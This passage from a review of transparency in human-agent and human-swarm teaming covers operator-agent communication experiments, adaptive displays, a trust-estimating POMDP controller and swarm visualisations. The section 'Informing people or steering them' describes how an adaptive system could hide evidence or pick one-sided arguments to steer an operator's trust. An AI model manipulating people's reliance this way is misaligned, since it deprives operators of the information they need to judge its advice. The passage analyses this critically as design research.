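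In the missing boat example, the operator responds to the phone call by making speed the top priority. The planner replies that it has interpreted this as a request to get a drone over the search area as early as possible, so it will send Drone A, which can arrive in 4 minutes but has only a 15% chance of finding the boat. The operator sees the mistake and explains that the aim is to find the people early, because they may be in cold water. The planner then proposes sending Drone B straight across the bay at full speed. The drone would arrive in 8 minutes instead of 11, but would have less fuel left for searching, so its chance of success would fall from 80% to 70%. The operator approves.

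The operator caught the mistake because the planner stated the consequences of its new understanding. If the planner had replied only that speed was now the top priority, the operator would have had no reason to object until Drone A took off.

In this exchange, the operator happened to receive the news, but often the change happens in the field and somebody has to notice it first. Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, note that the SAT model doesn't specify how a display should highlight changes or help a team negotiate. They propose a shared picture of the team's goals, called Goal Terrain, which would mark where events differ from the plan and offer alternatives. In their example, one person, two ground robots and a drone must clear a road before a convoy arrives. The drone can watch for enemy fighters or search for a remote detonator, but not both. If the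 team finds several suspicious packages instead of one, the display might suggest bringing more resources or diverting the convoy. They had only a rough drawing of the display and had not tested it.

### Giving an agent the purpose of an order

The planner misinterpreted the operator partly because the first message gave it a rule without explaining the rule's purpose. Military doctrine addresses this problem with the commander's intent, a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Subordinates can use it to decide what to do when they have no further orders.

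*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to robots. It argues that "meaningful human control", a popular standard for the responsible use of military AI, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. As robots become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command. The commander sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and leaves the details to subordinates. Command depends on shared understanding and on trust in both directions.

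War makes it harder to maintain that understanding. Hepworth and colleagues note that radio links may be slow or intermittent, a team leader may die, and a subordinate may lose track of the team's purpose. A robot that has lost its link can't ask what to do, so the operator needs to check the robot's understanding before it leaves.

The proposal is a conceptual argument illustrated by a fictional scenario, so it does not show that robots can follow intent reliably. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command, because so much depends on context. An agent that works from a broad purpose needs fewer instructions, but if it misunderstands the purpose, it may do more of the wrong thing before anyone notices.

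### A robot that asks questions

In 2019, Lakhmani described the dynamic model as untested and tested part of it in an experiment. A simulated robot searched a building while each of 40 participants watched the street outside and clicked buttons to identify people, vehicles and anyone approaching the entrance. The screen always showed the robot's own goal, reasons and forecast.

The experiment varied two features. On half the missions, a second panel showed the robot's estimate of the participant's goal, reasons and forecast. On half the missions, the robot sometimes interrupted with a two-choice question about the participant's current reasons. Every participant completed all four combinations, each lasting about six minutes. The table compares missions with and without questions.

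| Measure | With questions | Without questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events identified correctly, out of 28 | 26.49 | 26.94 | .02 |
| Events missed | 1.15 | 0.84 | .04 |
| How lifelike the robot seemed, from 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.67 | .02 |
| How likeable it seemed | 3.33 | 3.14 | .05 |
| How intelligent it seemed | 3.91 | 3.67 | .02 |

The robot's questions led to about one extra missed event in every three missions. That is a small effect in a laboratory, but in the field a missed event could be an armed person. Participants did not report a higher workload when the robot asked questions, so they may not have noticed that they were missing more events. Their trust in the robot and their situation awareness did not differ significantly either. They liked the robot more and thought it more intelligent when it asked questions, even though they did their own job slightly worse.

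The second panel had no significant effect by itself on any measure. It may have changed the effect of the questions, which reduced correct identifications only when the panel was absent. Lakhmani suggests that reading the panel took time or attention, which cancelled out the advantage of having no questions. Alternatively, the panel may have made the questions easier to answer. The difference was borderline (p = .05), so it only weakly supports either explanation.

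The panel may have improved answers to questions about comprehension and projection (p = .07 for both). However, the dissertation gives identical test statistics for the two kinds of question throughout. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of these results is doubtful. *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* (Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues, 2019) seems to report performance from the same experiment and should not count as a second one.

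The experiment could measure the drawbacks of two-way communication but was unlikely to detect its main benefit. The robot never misunderstood the participants, so they had nothing to correct. The simulation also followed a fixed script, so the second panel could not help anyone keep intruders out. Participants knew their own goals and had little reason to check how the robot represented those goals.

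### A robot that can be corrected

A later experiment, reported in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), included mistakes. The 32 participants did a similar task in light and heavy traffic. When somebody entered the area, the robot stated whether the person was dangerous and what they were doing, then asked whether this was right. Participants could confirm the statement or choose one of three corrections. The exchange ended there for the 15 participants in the directive group, but for the 17 in the nondirective group, the robot then reported whether it agreed with the answer.

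The two groups answered the robot's questions equally accurately. The nondirective group did worse at identifying people in the street, with 59% correct compared with 73% for the directive group, but not significantly so (p = .12). In heavy traffic, the nondirective group took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify an armed person, compared with 4.0 seconds for the directive group (p = .022). Trust and situation awareness did not differ between the groups, even though the robot could contradict people in the nondirective group.

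Wright and colleagues knew the experiment was too small to detect many real differences, so they based their conclusions mainly on the size of each difference rather than its p-value. They counted any difference larger than half a standard deviation. With groups of this size, about one comparison in six would show a difference that large by chance, and they made dozens of comparisons. The slower responses in heavy traffic are plausible, because those participants had another message to read, but the experiment needs repeating.

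It also can't show whether two-way communication is better than one-way reporting, because both groups communicated in both directions. The participants' corrections did not change the mission. Wright and colleagues write that earlier work showed the benefits of two-way communication, and cite the 2018 article and a 2019 study by Lakhmani and colleagues. But the 2018 article proposes the dynamic model without testing it, and in Lakhmani's experiment the questions improved only people's impressions of the robot.

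A fair test of the dynamic model would use a robot that sometimes misunderstands its operator and acts on the misunderstanding unless the operator corrects it. Some participants could see and change what the robot believed, while others would see only its plans. If the first group completed more missions despite the interruptions, that would be direct evidence for the model.

### When to ask and when to infer

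Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how often the agent would otherwise be wrong. If it judges the operator's priorities correctly 95% of the time and asks every time, it will interrupt 20 times, on average, to prevent one mistake. That is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than 20 times as much harm as an interruption. A drone should probably ask before abandoning a search, but not before choosing between two similar routes.

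Designers can make questions less disruptive. Lakhmani suggests letting people answer aloud, since the main task already occupied their eyes and hands, though a soldier who has to stay quiet couldn't. Wright and colleagues describe a study by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area, and some finished what they were doing before answering its questions. An agent could let people delay any answer that isn't urgent.

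The same study shows why an agent can't leave it to the operator to ask all the questions. Participants could ask the robot about its status and progress, but none did. They thought they could tell how it was doing from its behaviour, and some misunderstood how it worked. People who don't know they have misunderstood an agent may therefore leave the "privileged loop" unused when they most need it.

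The agent could instead infer what the operator wants or can handle, but behaviour is often ambiguous. Someone staring at the building's entrance might be guarding it or waiting for the robot to come out. Workload is also hard to infer. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, eye tracking suggested that the nondirective group was working harder, while questionnaires showed no overall difference, and the directive group reported higher physical demand (p = .057). An agent that relied on eye tracking might therefore have offered help to a different group than one that relied on questionnaires. Displays that change automatically with the operator's workload depend on the same uncertain estimates.

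Even a correct estimate has to arrive in time. Jessie Chen, who led development of the SAT model, said in *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) that two-way transparency "can be quite challenging to implement in real time". The interface has to keep both sides up to date without overburdening the person.

Estimating fatigue or stress also requires personal data. Wright and colleagues recorded no video of participants' eyes or faces, which made their eye tracking less intrusive. But they used pupil size and blinks to estimate mental workload, so the data could still be sensitive. Soldiers who expect their commanders to see such estimates might try to appear less tired than they are, and the agent would then overestimate how much they can handle. An agent could instead ask whether the operator has time for a message. That would be another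 interruption, but it would let the operator decide what to disclose.

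## Deciding when to show more

The planner in the missing boat example has more to report than an operator can read at every moment. A designer who doesn't want all of it on the screen all the time has three main options:

- **Adaptable transparency:** the operator chooses. The display shows Drone B's route, and the operator clicks to see why the planner picked that drone.
- **Adaptive transparency:** the system chooses, using an estimate of the operator's state. It might shorten the explanation when the operator seems overloaded.
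- **Transparency by task phase:** the amount and kind of detail follow the stage of the work. The display gives reasons while the operator is approving a plan, and progress reports once the drone is in the air.

Adaptable displays depend on operators knowing when they need help, and adaptive displays depend on the system correctly estimating when operators need it. A phase-based display avoids both dependencies, but it fails if the system doesn't detect a phase change.

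### Letting the operator ask

Tatasciore and colleagues had reason to think that letting students choose might help. Students who ask for the Recommender's bar charts presumably expect to learn something from them, so they might study the charts more closely than students who get them automatically. Closer study could help them catch bad advice, which the fuller display had not done on its own.

In the first experiment, students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose the basic or the fuller display. Each mission was labeled low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost students more of their bonus. In the second experiment, students began each mission with the basic display and could click to see the fuller one at any time.

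| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| When they chose | Before seeing the advice | At any point in the mission |
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Students used the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions, even though it appeared at once and added little clutter. They chose it more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions where they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the others at 3.9. They chose it on 40% of missions labeled high-risk and 37% of those labeled low-risk, which was not a significant difference. The researchers doubt that students failed to take the risk seriously, because the same kind of bonus scheme had worked for Loft and colleagues.

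In both experiments, students accepted more correct advice when they had the choice than with the basic display alone, but their correct rejections and their sensitivity did not differ significantly from those with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they reported a higher workload when they had to choose, although that block had only half as many missions. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no significant difference.

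One likely reason is that a mission's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the advice is wrong. In the first experiment, students chose whether to see more information before they saw the advice, so they could not base that choice on whether a recommendation looked suspicious. In the second they could, but the basic display did not show which conditions the Recommender had counted, so students could not tell from it whether a storm had been left out.

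A student who opens the fuller display on 40% of missions, without knowing which advice is wrong, will see the extra information for about four of the ten wrong plans in a block. To catch as many extra mistakes as they would with a permanent display, the student must benefit 2.5 times as much from each viewing. Letting students open the display when they choose could still be worthwhile on a crowded screen, where hiding the charts would make other information easier to find, but the experiments deliberately avoided clutter.

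The experiments can't show whether students used the charts better when they had asked for them. Comparing missions with and without a request would be misleading, because students asked for help on the harder ones. A fairer test would let one group choose their displays, then give each member of a second group the same missions and sequence of displays as someone in the first. The two groups would then differ only in whether they had chosen the displays.

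### Asking instead of sitting through everything

Results from a University of Melbourne study were more favourable to letting people choose. In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), people either opened whichever parts of an agent's explanation they wanted (demand-driven transparency) or had to step through every part in a fixed order (sequential transparency). According to the abstract, demand-driven transparency increased trust and maintained, and at times improved, performance and usability.

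The workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018) contain an early account of this work. In the experiment, 36 students planned the surveillance of sites on land and at sea. The agent proposed two plans, and students could choose one or reject both. Separate tabs showed the facts the agent had used, its inferences from them, and its forecasts with their uncertainty.

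Students who could choose what to read took about 15% less time (p = .04) and rated their trust higher (4.04 compared with 3.66, p = .01). They made the right choice 55% of the time, compared with 51% for sequential transparency, but this difference was not significant. According to the account, demand-driven transparency also reduced workload and made the system much easier to use. However, the account includes no workload figures, and the difference in usability ratings was not significant (p = .25).

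These results are compatible with the Australian ones because the comparisons differ. Vered and colleagues compared letting people choose which pages to view with making them go through every page, and people who can skip pages will naturally finish sooner. Tatasciore and colleagues compared choice with a display that showed everything at once, where people could already skip the charts by not looking at them.

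According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Vered's participants asked for the fuller information on 68% of trials, well above the rates in Tatasciore's experiments. Vered's participants may have needed it more, because their scenario was designed to be too complex to manage without the agent's advice, whereas the Recommender's basic display contains everything a student needs to work out the answer.

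Some people will not ask for more information even when they should. In the second Australian experiment, 21 students never opened the fuller display, so with adaptable transparency they saw only the basic one. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing operators a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps based on their past results. This could help people who misjudge their abilities, but it would not alert them to bad advice on missions that look easy.

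### Estimating what the operator needs

A system that estimates the operator's state can offer help without waiting for a request. The most detailed worked example is *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), in which Akash, McMahon and colleagues at Purdue University built a controller that chooses a display based on estimates of a person's trust and workload.

Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, half of which on average contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. The participant then chose which to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour was injured and lost another 20 seconds.

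The low-transparency display showed only the robot's finding and recommendation. The medium display added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected, and the high display also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier. The model has seven parts, written (S, A, O, T, E, R, γ):

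- S is the set of hidden states. Trust and workload can each be low or high, which gives four combinations.
- A is the set of actions. Each action combines the robot's recommendation, whether its last recommendation was right, and one of the three displays. The controller can choose only the display.
- O is the set of observations: whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to decide.
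- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s changes to state s′ after action a.
- E(o | s) is the probability of seeing behaviour o from a person in state s.
- R is the reward, which the controller tries to maximise.
- γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. Akash and colleagues set it at 0.9375, so the last building in a mission counts a little over a third as much as the first.

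They estimated the probabilities from 196 people who had used each display for a whole mission. To simplify the model, they assumed that trust affects only whether people follow the robot and workload affects only how fast people respond.

### Updating the estimate

The controller stores a probability b(s) for each hidden state and revises it after every decision:

b′(s′) = E(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o)

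The sum predicts how likely each state is after the robot's recommendation, before the person responds. Multiplying by E(o | s′) gives more weight to the states that make the observed behaviour likely. Dividing by P(o), the total of these products over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The table shows one update for trust. The starting probabilities and the chances of rejecting advice are the fitted values. The transition probabilities are invented: 90% of people with high trust keep it, and 30% of people with low trust move to high trust. The person then rejects the robot's recommendation.

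| Step | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Prediction after the recommendation | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Chance of rejecting the advice in this state | 0.021 | 0.997 |
| Prediction × chance | 0.018 | 0.177 |
| New estimate, after dividing by the total | 0.09 | 0.91 |

One rejection cuts the estimated probability of high trust from 82% to 9%. If the person had accepted, it would have risen above 99.9%.

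Response times change the workload estimate less. In the fitted distributions, a two-second response is nearly five times as likely under high workload as under low workload. Without the transition step, such a response would raise the estimated probability of high workload from its starting value of 69% to about 91%.

### Trading accuracy against time

The reward has one part for the choice of armour and one for the speed of the decision:

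R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is minus the expected number of seconds lost through the armour choice, and R_W is minus the expected response time. The designer sets the weight ζ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more importance to choosing the right armour.

The controller uses these rewards to calculate Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s. Because the state is hidden, the controller averages Q over its current estimates of the state and picks the display with the highest average. As a shortcut, the calculation assumes the state will become known after the next action, so the controller never picks a display just to learn more about the person from their response.

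With equal weights, the controller mostly used the medium display and never showed the thermal images, which took too long to read. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when it was almost certain that trust was high, giving a person who would otherwise follow the robot a chance to see when it was wrong.

Akash and colleagues tested these policies in two further experiments, analysing data from 100 and 97 people. Among the fixed displays, the high one led to the best armour decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between the low and high displays on both measures. The policy with ζ at 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than the medium display.

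The controller therefore let designers choose a balance between accuracy and speed, but it was less accurate than the high display and slower than the low one. A much simpler program that showed the thermal images for a random half of the buildings might offer the same balance, since its results would probably also fall between those of the fixed displays. To show that estimating trust and workload is worth the effort, researchers would have to compare the controller with a random policy that shows each display equally often.

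### When the estimate is wrong

The model's trust estimate does little more than record the person's last decision, as the worked update shows. This conflicts with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Someone who sees a gunman in a thermal image and overrules the robot has used the display as intended, but the controller will estimate that their trust is low.

Rejecting the robot's advice could also be sensible without any images. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance that gunmen are present. Following the advice adds 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while heavy armour always adds 7. Participants did not know the robot's error rate, but anyone who worked it out should have worn heavy armour whenever they had no other information. The controller can't distinguish this good strategy from distrust. It may also wrongly classify careful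 reading as overload, because a person who examines seven images will respond slowly.

Asking people how much they trust the system avoids some of these mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose invented patients, with advice from a simulated AI assistant. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

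The assistant then adapted to these ratings by giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. These results are good evidence that adapting to trust can help when the system has a direct rating of that trust.

Removing the ratings was harder. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from the interactions alone, but none accurately predicted when it was low or high. An operator supervising drones can't stop to rate their trust after every decision, so the need for ratings is a serious obstacle to using the method in the field.

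*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) models trust using data from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. The model has different equations for good and bad performance by the robots, so it can represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. The paper also groups people whose trust changes in similar ways. A system could then assign a new operator to a group and track their trust with few questions, instead of collecting enough answers to fit a separate model for that person.

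The right display depends on whether the agent's current plan is sound as well as on how much the operator trusts the agent. Even with a perfect estimate of trust, the system would therefore need to estimate its own reliability. If that reliability estimate is wrong, an adaptive display could remove the explanation from the plan that the operator most needs to check.

### Displays that change by themselves

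Akash and colleagues' controller sometimes switched displays rapidly from one building to the next. They had fitted its model to people who used one display for a whole mission, so it left out any effect that switching itself might have on trust or workload. Switching may also have hindered the Australian students whose display varied from mission to mission.

A display that changes how much it shows can also make missing information ambiguous. If the system normally shows a range for a drone's arrival time but hides the range when the operator is busy, the operator may conclude that the estimate is now certain. The display could prevent this by keeping every item in a fixed place and marking where it has hidden something.

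Allied IMPACT, an international successor to the base-defence prototype, handles changes less abruptly. Wark and colleagues, in the proceedings edited by Madumal and colleagues, describe how it lets one person supervise more than a dozen vehicles. The system records which reports and programs contributed to each output, so it can trace, for example, why a new intelligence report means a drone needs a different task. It arranges the explanation as a tree, with the central point at the root and supporting detail on the branches. It can cut branches to suit the operator's workload and what they probably already know.

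The operator may be dealing with several events at once, so the system sends a notice that an explanation is available before it changes the screen. The paper demonstrates the design but does not test it on operators, so whether the system cuts the right branches is unknown.

### Informing people or steering them

An adaptive system can change the display to help operators judge the advice, or to make them more likely to follow it. The controller in the armour experiment did some of both. When the robot recommended light armour, following bad advice could cause an injury, so the controller guarded against too much trust. The controller tried to raise trust when the robot recommended heavy armour.

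In that case, steering people served their interests. People lost 7 seconds by following a recommendation of heavy armour and an average of 17 by ignoring it. But this benefit depended on a reward that counted the person's lost time. Akash and colleagues found that the low-transparency display sometimes kept trust highest. If a designer rewarded agreement with the robot instead, the same mathematics could lead the controller to hide the thermal images from the people who most needed them.

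Srinivasan and Thomason's method raises a subtler problem, because its explanations are one-sided. A doctor who doubts the assistant sees only the case for a diagnosis, while one who trusts it sees only the case against, even if the patient and evidence are the same. This led to better decisions on average, but a doctor who discovers that the assistant chooses its arguments based on how much the doctor trusts it has good reason to discount them.

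A system can instead adapt how people engage with the evidence without changing the evidence itself. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested forced pauses, which gave people time to think without adding an argument for either side. The pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. That makes sense, since someone who doubts the advice needs a reason to accept it, and a pause doesn't supply one. The display could show that person the reasons for and against together.

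### Following the phase of the task

A display that changes with the task needs no estimate of what the operator is thinking. The table uses invented details to show how this might work for the missing boat.

| Phase | What the operator has to decide | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whether to approve Drone B | Its thermal camera, and the projected results for both drones |
| Execution | Whether the plan is still working | Position, remaining fuel, and any change in the arrival time |
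| Failure | Whether to take over, and how soon | "Thermal camera lost. Drone B will turn back in 40 seconds unless you redirect it." |

Reasons matter most during planning, when the operator can still easily choose another drone. During the flight, the operator mainly needs to know whether events match the forecast. If the drone reaches the bay in 11 minutes as predicted, repeating why the planner chose that drone only adds clutter.

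When something fails, the operator has more to understand and less time to understand it. The algorithm's inner workings may be most useful at this point, as Zou and Borst's participants thought, but reading about them could take time the operator needs to act. A display could therefore change the kind of information it shows before increasing the amount. It would first show what has stopped working, what the drone will do by itself and how long the operator has to intervene. The diagnosis could follow once the drone is safe.

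Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe actions by human operators of autonomous ships are concentrated in emergencies and in handovers, when a person on shore takes control. Some shore operators stay on standby until the ship sends a request for help, so they may begin a handover knowing little about the situation. To reduce overload and help people take over in time, the review proposes a design for a display that combines explanations with real-time estimates of the operator's state. The display would be as vulnerable to wrong estimates as the armour controller.

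A phase-based display can mislead the operator because the system may not detect that a failure has begun. If Drone B's camera freezes on an old image and the software misses it, the display will stay in its execution phase and report normal progress. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping some evidence visible in every phase, such as the time of the latest camera image, and by letting the operator open the full explanation at any point. The operator would still have to notice that the time had stopped changing.

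## Showing the state and intent of a swarm

If a search team replaces Drone B with 200 small drones, there may be no central plan for a display to explain. In a robot swarm, each member follows simple rules based on what it senses or hears nearby. The group's behaviour emerges from those rules, and no robot stores the route the group follows. In one common model, each robot moves away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards those that are far away, and otherwise flies in the same direction as the robots around it.

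Other swarms work more like honeybees choosing a new nest. Scouts inspect possible sites, return to the group and recruit others to the sites they favour. When enough scouts support one site, the whole group moves there.

### Why reports from each robot stop working

One problem is the number of robots. *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, 2020) cites laboratory studies that put the human attention span at roughly five to nine entities. If 200 drones each sent a one-line report and the operator needed two seconds to read each one, reading them all would take nearly seven minutes.

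Reading every drone's report might still not reveal why the swarm is leaving the bay. Each drone could truthfully report that it is flying north-east because its neighbours are. The explanation lies in the group's history: which drones found something, which others they recruited, and how support spread.

The reports may also arrive late or not at all. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams point out in *Transparency* (2019) that earlier research on human-swarm systems assumed perfect communication, which real swarms will not have because of their limited bandwidth, changing environments and large numbers.

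### What a display can show instead

For a swarm that moves as a group, a display can show its centre, its spread and where its members are densest. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of four displays in which people predicted a swarm's future state. One showed the position and heading of every robot, and another showed only the centre and an ellipse around the swarm. The other two showed a few selected robots, either at the edge of the swarm or spaced evenly through it. People predicted the swarm's position and shape most accurately with the full display and with the ellipse. The ellipse also needs only five numbers to draw, compared with 600 for the positions and headings of 200 robots.

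When a swarm has to choose between sites, the display can show the sites, how many members support each one, and which one the swarm will probably choose. Some designs draw a ring around the swarm's base that bulges in the direction with the most support.

The three SAT levels can describe a swarm if they refer to the group. The table gives an invented example in which 200 drones have to agree on where to search next.

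| Level | What the display reports about the swarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 drones are exploring, 70 favour the sandbank and 20 favour the cove. |
| 2 | The drones rate the sandbank at 75 out of 100 and the cove at 90. The sandbank is closer, so drones return from it sooner and recruit more often. |
| 3 | At the current rate, the swarm will move to the sandbank in about three minutes. |
| 3, uncertainty | 15 drones have not reported for five minutes, so their support may have changed. |

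With Level 1 alone, the operator would probably assume that the sandbank is the better site. Level 2 shows that the sandbank is winning because it is close. No individual drone stores this reason, so software has to work it out from the whole group's records.

### Commands that take time to spread

Suppose the operator now orders the swarm to ignore the sandbank. If drones receive orders only at their base, those still out searching will keep supporting the sandbank until they return. The operator sees little change and may repeat the order or try a different one, disturbing a swarm that was already starting to respond. Researchers call the time an operator should let a swarm settle before giving it another command "neglect benevolence".

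*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a communication delay made a swarm harder to control. When the display also showed each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead, operators with the delay performed as well as operators without the delay. In another experiment, people learned sooner to time their commands well when the design made it easier to see the robots as a group than when it showed only individual positions.

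Roundtree and colleagues cite a study in which people influenced a swarm's choice of site by placing beacons. Light intervention worked best when the information about the sites was reliable, but more intervention helped when it was inaccurate or incomplete. An operator therefore needs to know how good the swarm's information is as well as which site it favours.

### Two hundred dots or one icon

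Roundtree and colleagues compared a display of individual drones with a display of the group. One operator supervised four swarms of 200 simulated drones each over an urban area. Each swarm had to find the most valuable target within 500 metres of its base, move the base there, and repeat the process. The swarms could do this by themselves, but the operator could help.

A swarm committed to a target when 30% of its drones supported it, and started moving when 50% did. The operator could use the command "investigate" to send ten uncommitted drones to support a target, "abandon" to have the swarm ignore a target, and "decide" to start the move early if at least 30% of the drones already supported the target. The drones received these commands only at their base.

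The individual display showed all 800 drones as moving dots, coloured by whether they were exploring, favouring a target or committed to one. The collective display replaced each swarm's dots with one four-part icon, and each part grew brighter as more drones entered the state it represented. Each target's icon showed its value in green and its support in blue. In both displays, the operator could open windows with exact numbers.

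Each display had 28 participants, and the analysis covered 12 decisions from each person. The last column shows how the swarms performed in simulation without an operator. A range in that column means the simulations for the two displays produced slightly different results.

| Measure | Individual drones | Collective icons | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best target chosen, all decisions | 75% | 88% | 74–75% |
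| Best target chosen, easy decisions | 81% | 94% | 77% |
| Best target chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 81% | 62–64% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Questions about the current state answered correctly | 59% | 92% | |
| Questions about its meaning answered correctly | 72% | 88% | |
| Questions about what would happen next answered correctly | 65% | 90% | |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 62 | 57 | |

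People using the icons chose better targets than people watching the dots, decided slightly faster and answered more questions correctly at all three levels of situation awareness. These differences were all significant. Both groups reached decisions sooner than the unaided swarms, but only people using the icons chose the best target noticeably more often.

The difference in workload comes almost entirely from the part of the NASA-TLX where people rate their own performance, on which a worse rating adds to the workload score. Without that part, the two totals are about 51 and 52. People also reported significantly more mental demand with the icons, so the evidence does not show that a summary is less work to use.

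A larger weakness of the comparison is that the two groups came from separate studies at different universities, with different software and screens, and participants were not randomly assigned to a display. The order of the trials also differed, because everyone in the individual-display group started with the algorithm in the table, while some of the other group first practised with a similar one. These differences could explain some of the 25-percentage-point gap in overall awareness scores, but probably not all of it.

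It is also unclear how much the icons helped. People using the collective display relied heavily on the windows with exact numbers, and 16 of the 24 awareness questions depended on information in those windows. People watching the dots could roughly judge support from where the drones went, so they may have had less reason to look up the numbers. Showing the same numbers permanently on both displays would separate the effect of the icons from that of the numbers.

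In their other 2020 paper, Roundtree and colleagues added results for a simpler algorithm, whose drones could find and assess targets but needed the operator to reach agreement. Accuracy was 75% with the dots, as before, and 93% with the icons. Decisions took about 80 seconds longer with either display, and people answered fewer questions about the future correctly. The researchers concluded that no combination of display and algorithm was best on every measure. Both papers used the same 56 people, so the second is not independent evidence for the icons.

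Summaries do not suit every task. In a 2018 comparison by Roundtree, Manning and Adams, operators guided a swarm towards some places and away from others, and abstract displays worked less well than showing every robot. This is probably because the positions of individual robots matter more in steering than in choosing between two search areas, where the operator mainly needs to know how much support each area has. An ellipse that overlaps a cliff, for example, does not show whether any drone is about to hit it.

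### Several operators sharing the same robots

When a swarm has more than one operator, a robot that suddenly turns away might be faulty, following its normal rules or obeying another operator. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this problem with real robots in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021). Eighteen students worked in pairs, and each pair had eight minutes to move six objects with nine robots. They gave orders by dragging virtual objects and robots on a tablet's camera view. If both people gave orders to the same robot, it followed the most recent order.

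Each pair played four games, one with each version of the display:

- No transparency: the students could send commands but received no information back through the tablet.
- Central transparency: labels and arrows on the robots in view showed their task and direction, along with any commands from the other person.
- Peripheral transparency: panels at the edge of the screen had an icon for every robot and object, and a log listed the other person's last three actions.
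- Mixed transparency: the display had both sets of features.

Students rated the mixed display highest for the amount and quality of its information, and for helping them understand what their partner was doing and why. They also reported the least effort with it, and most ranked it first. Central transparency was best for understanding the robots, while peripheral transparency produced the highest overall trust and the least frustration. Ten of the 18 students preferred central to peripheral transparency, which is too close to an even split to show a real preference.

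The number of points earned did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = .135), but with only nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. Practice also made the displays harder to compare, because scores tended to rise from game to game. But scores fell or stayed the same when pairs played without transparency after using another display, which suggests that information from the robots helped. Still, the experiment is better evidence of what people like than of what helps them finish the job, and its situation awareness results were also self-ratings.

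Patel and colleagues match their features to the SAT levels and place information about a partner's commands at Level 3. A partner's last command helps predict what the robots will do, but it is not a forecast. This is another example of the inconsistent sorting that Skraaning and colleagues criticise.

Nine robots are also few enough for each to have its own icon, but a panel with 200 icons would be much harder to read. The blinking red mark that the panel put on a robot with an error is the feature most likely to work in a larger group, because it drew attention to that robot without requiring anyone to check the others.

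### An architecture for transparency and trust

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) distinguish terms that researchers often use as synonyms. They treat transparency as the overarching concept, with interpretability, explainability and predictability beneath it. Together these support the operator's situation awareness, which lets people and swarms work together in a trustworthy way.

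For the search swarm, interpretability could mean translating the drones' signals into terms the operator understands, such as "35% of the swarm favours the sandbank". Explainability would then mean showing why those drones favour it, and predictability would mean showing whether the swarm is about to move there.

The last two correspond roughly to Levels 2 and 3 of the SAT model. Interpretability has no level of its own, because the model mostly assumes that an agent can already state its goal and plan. A swarm needs this extra step even for Level 1, since no drone signals what the group favours. If the software that combines the signals makes a mistake, the reasons and forecasts based on its output will also be wrong. The architecture is a conceptual proposal, so experiments are needed to test whether designs based on it improve trust calibration.

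*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on using swarms in emergencies, lists traceability alongside transparency and explainability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a swarm behaved. The paper argues that people cannot share responsibility for a swarm that nobody understands. It also warns that the way developers combine sensor data largely determines what an operator can later see, and that explanations are much easier to build in from the start than to add afterwards.

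### What a summary can hide

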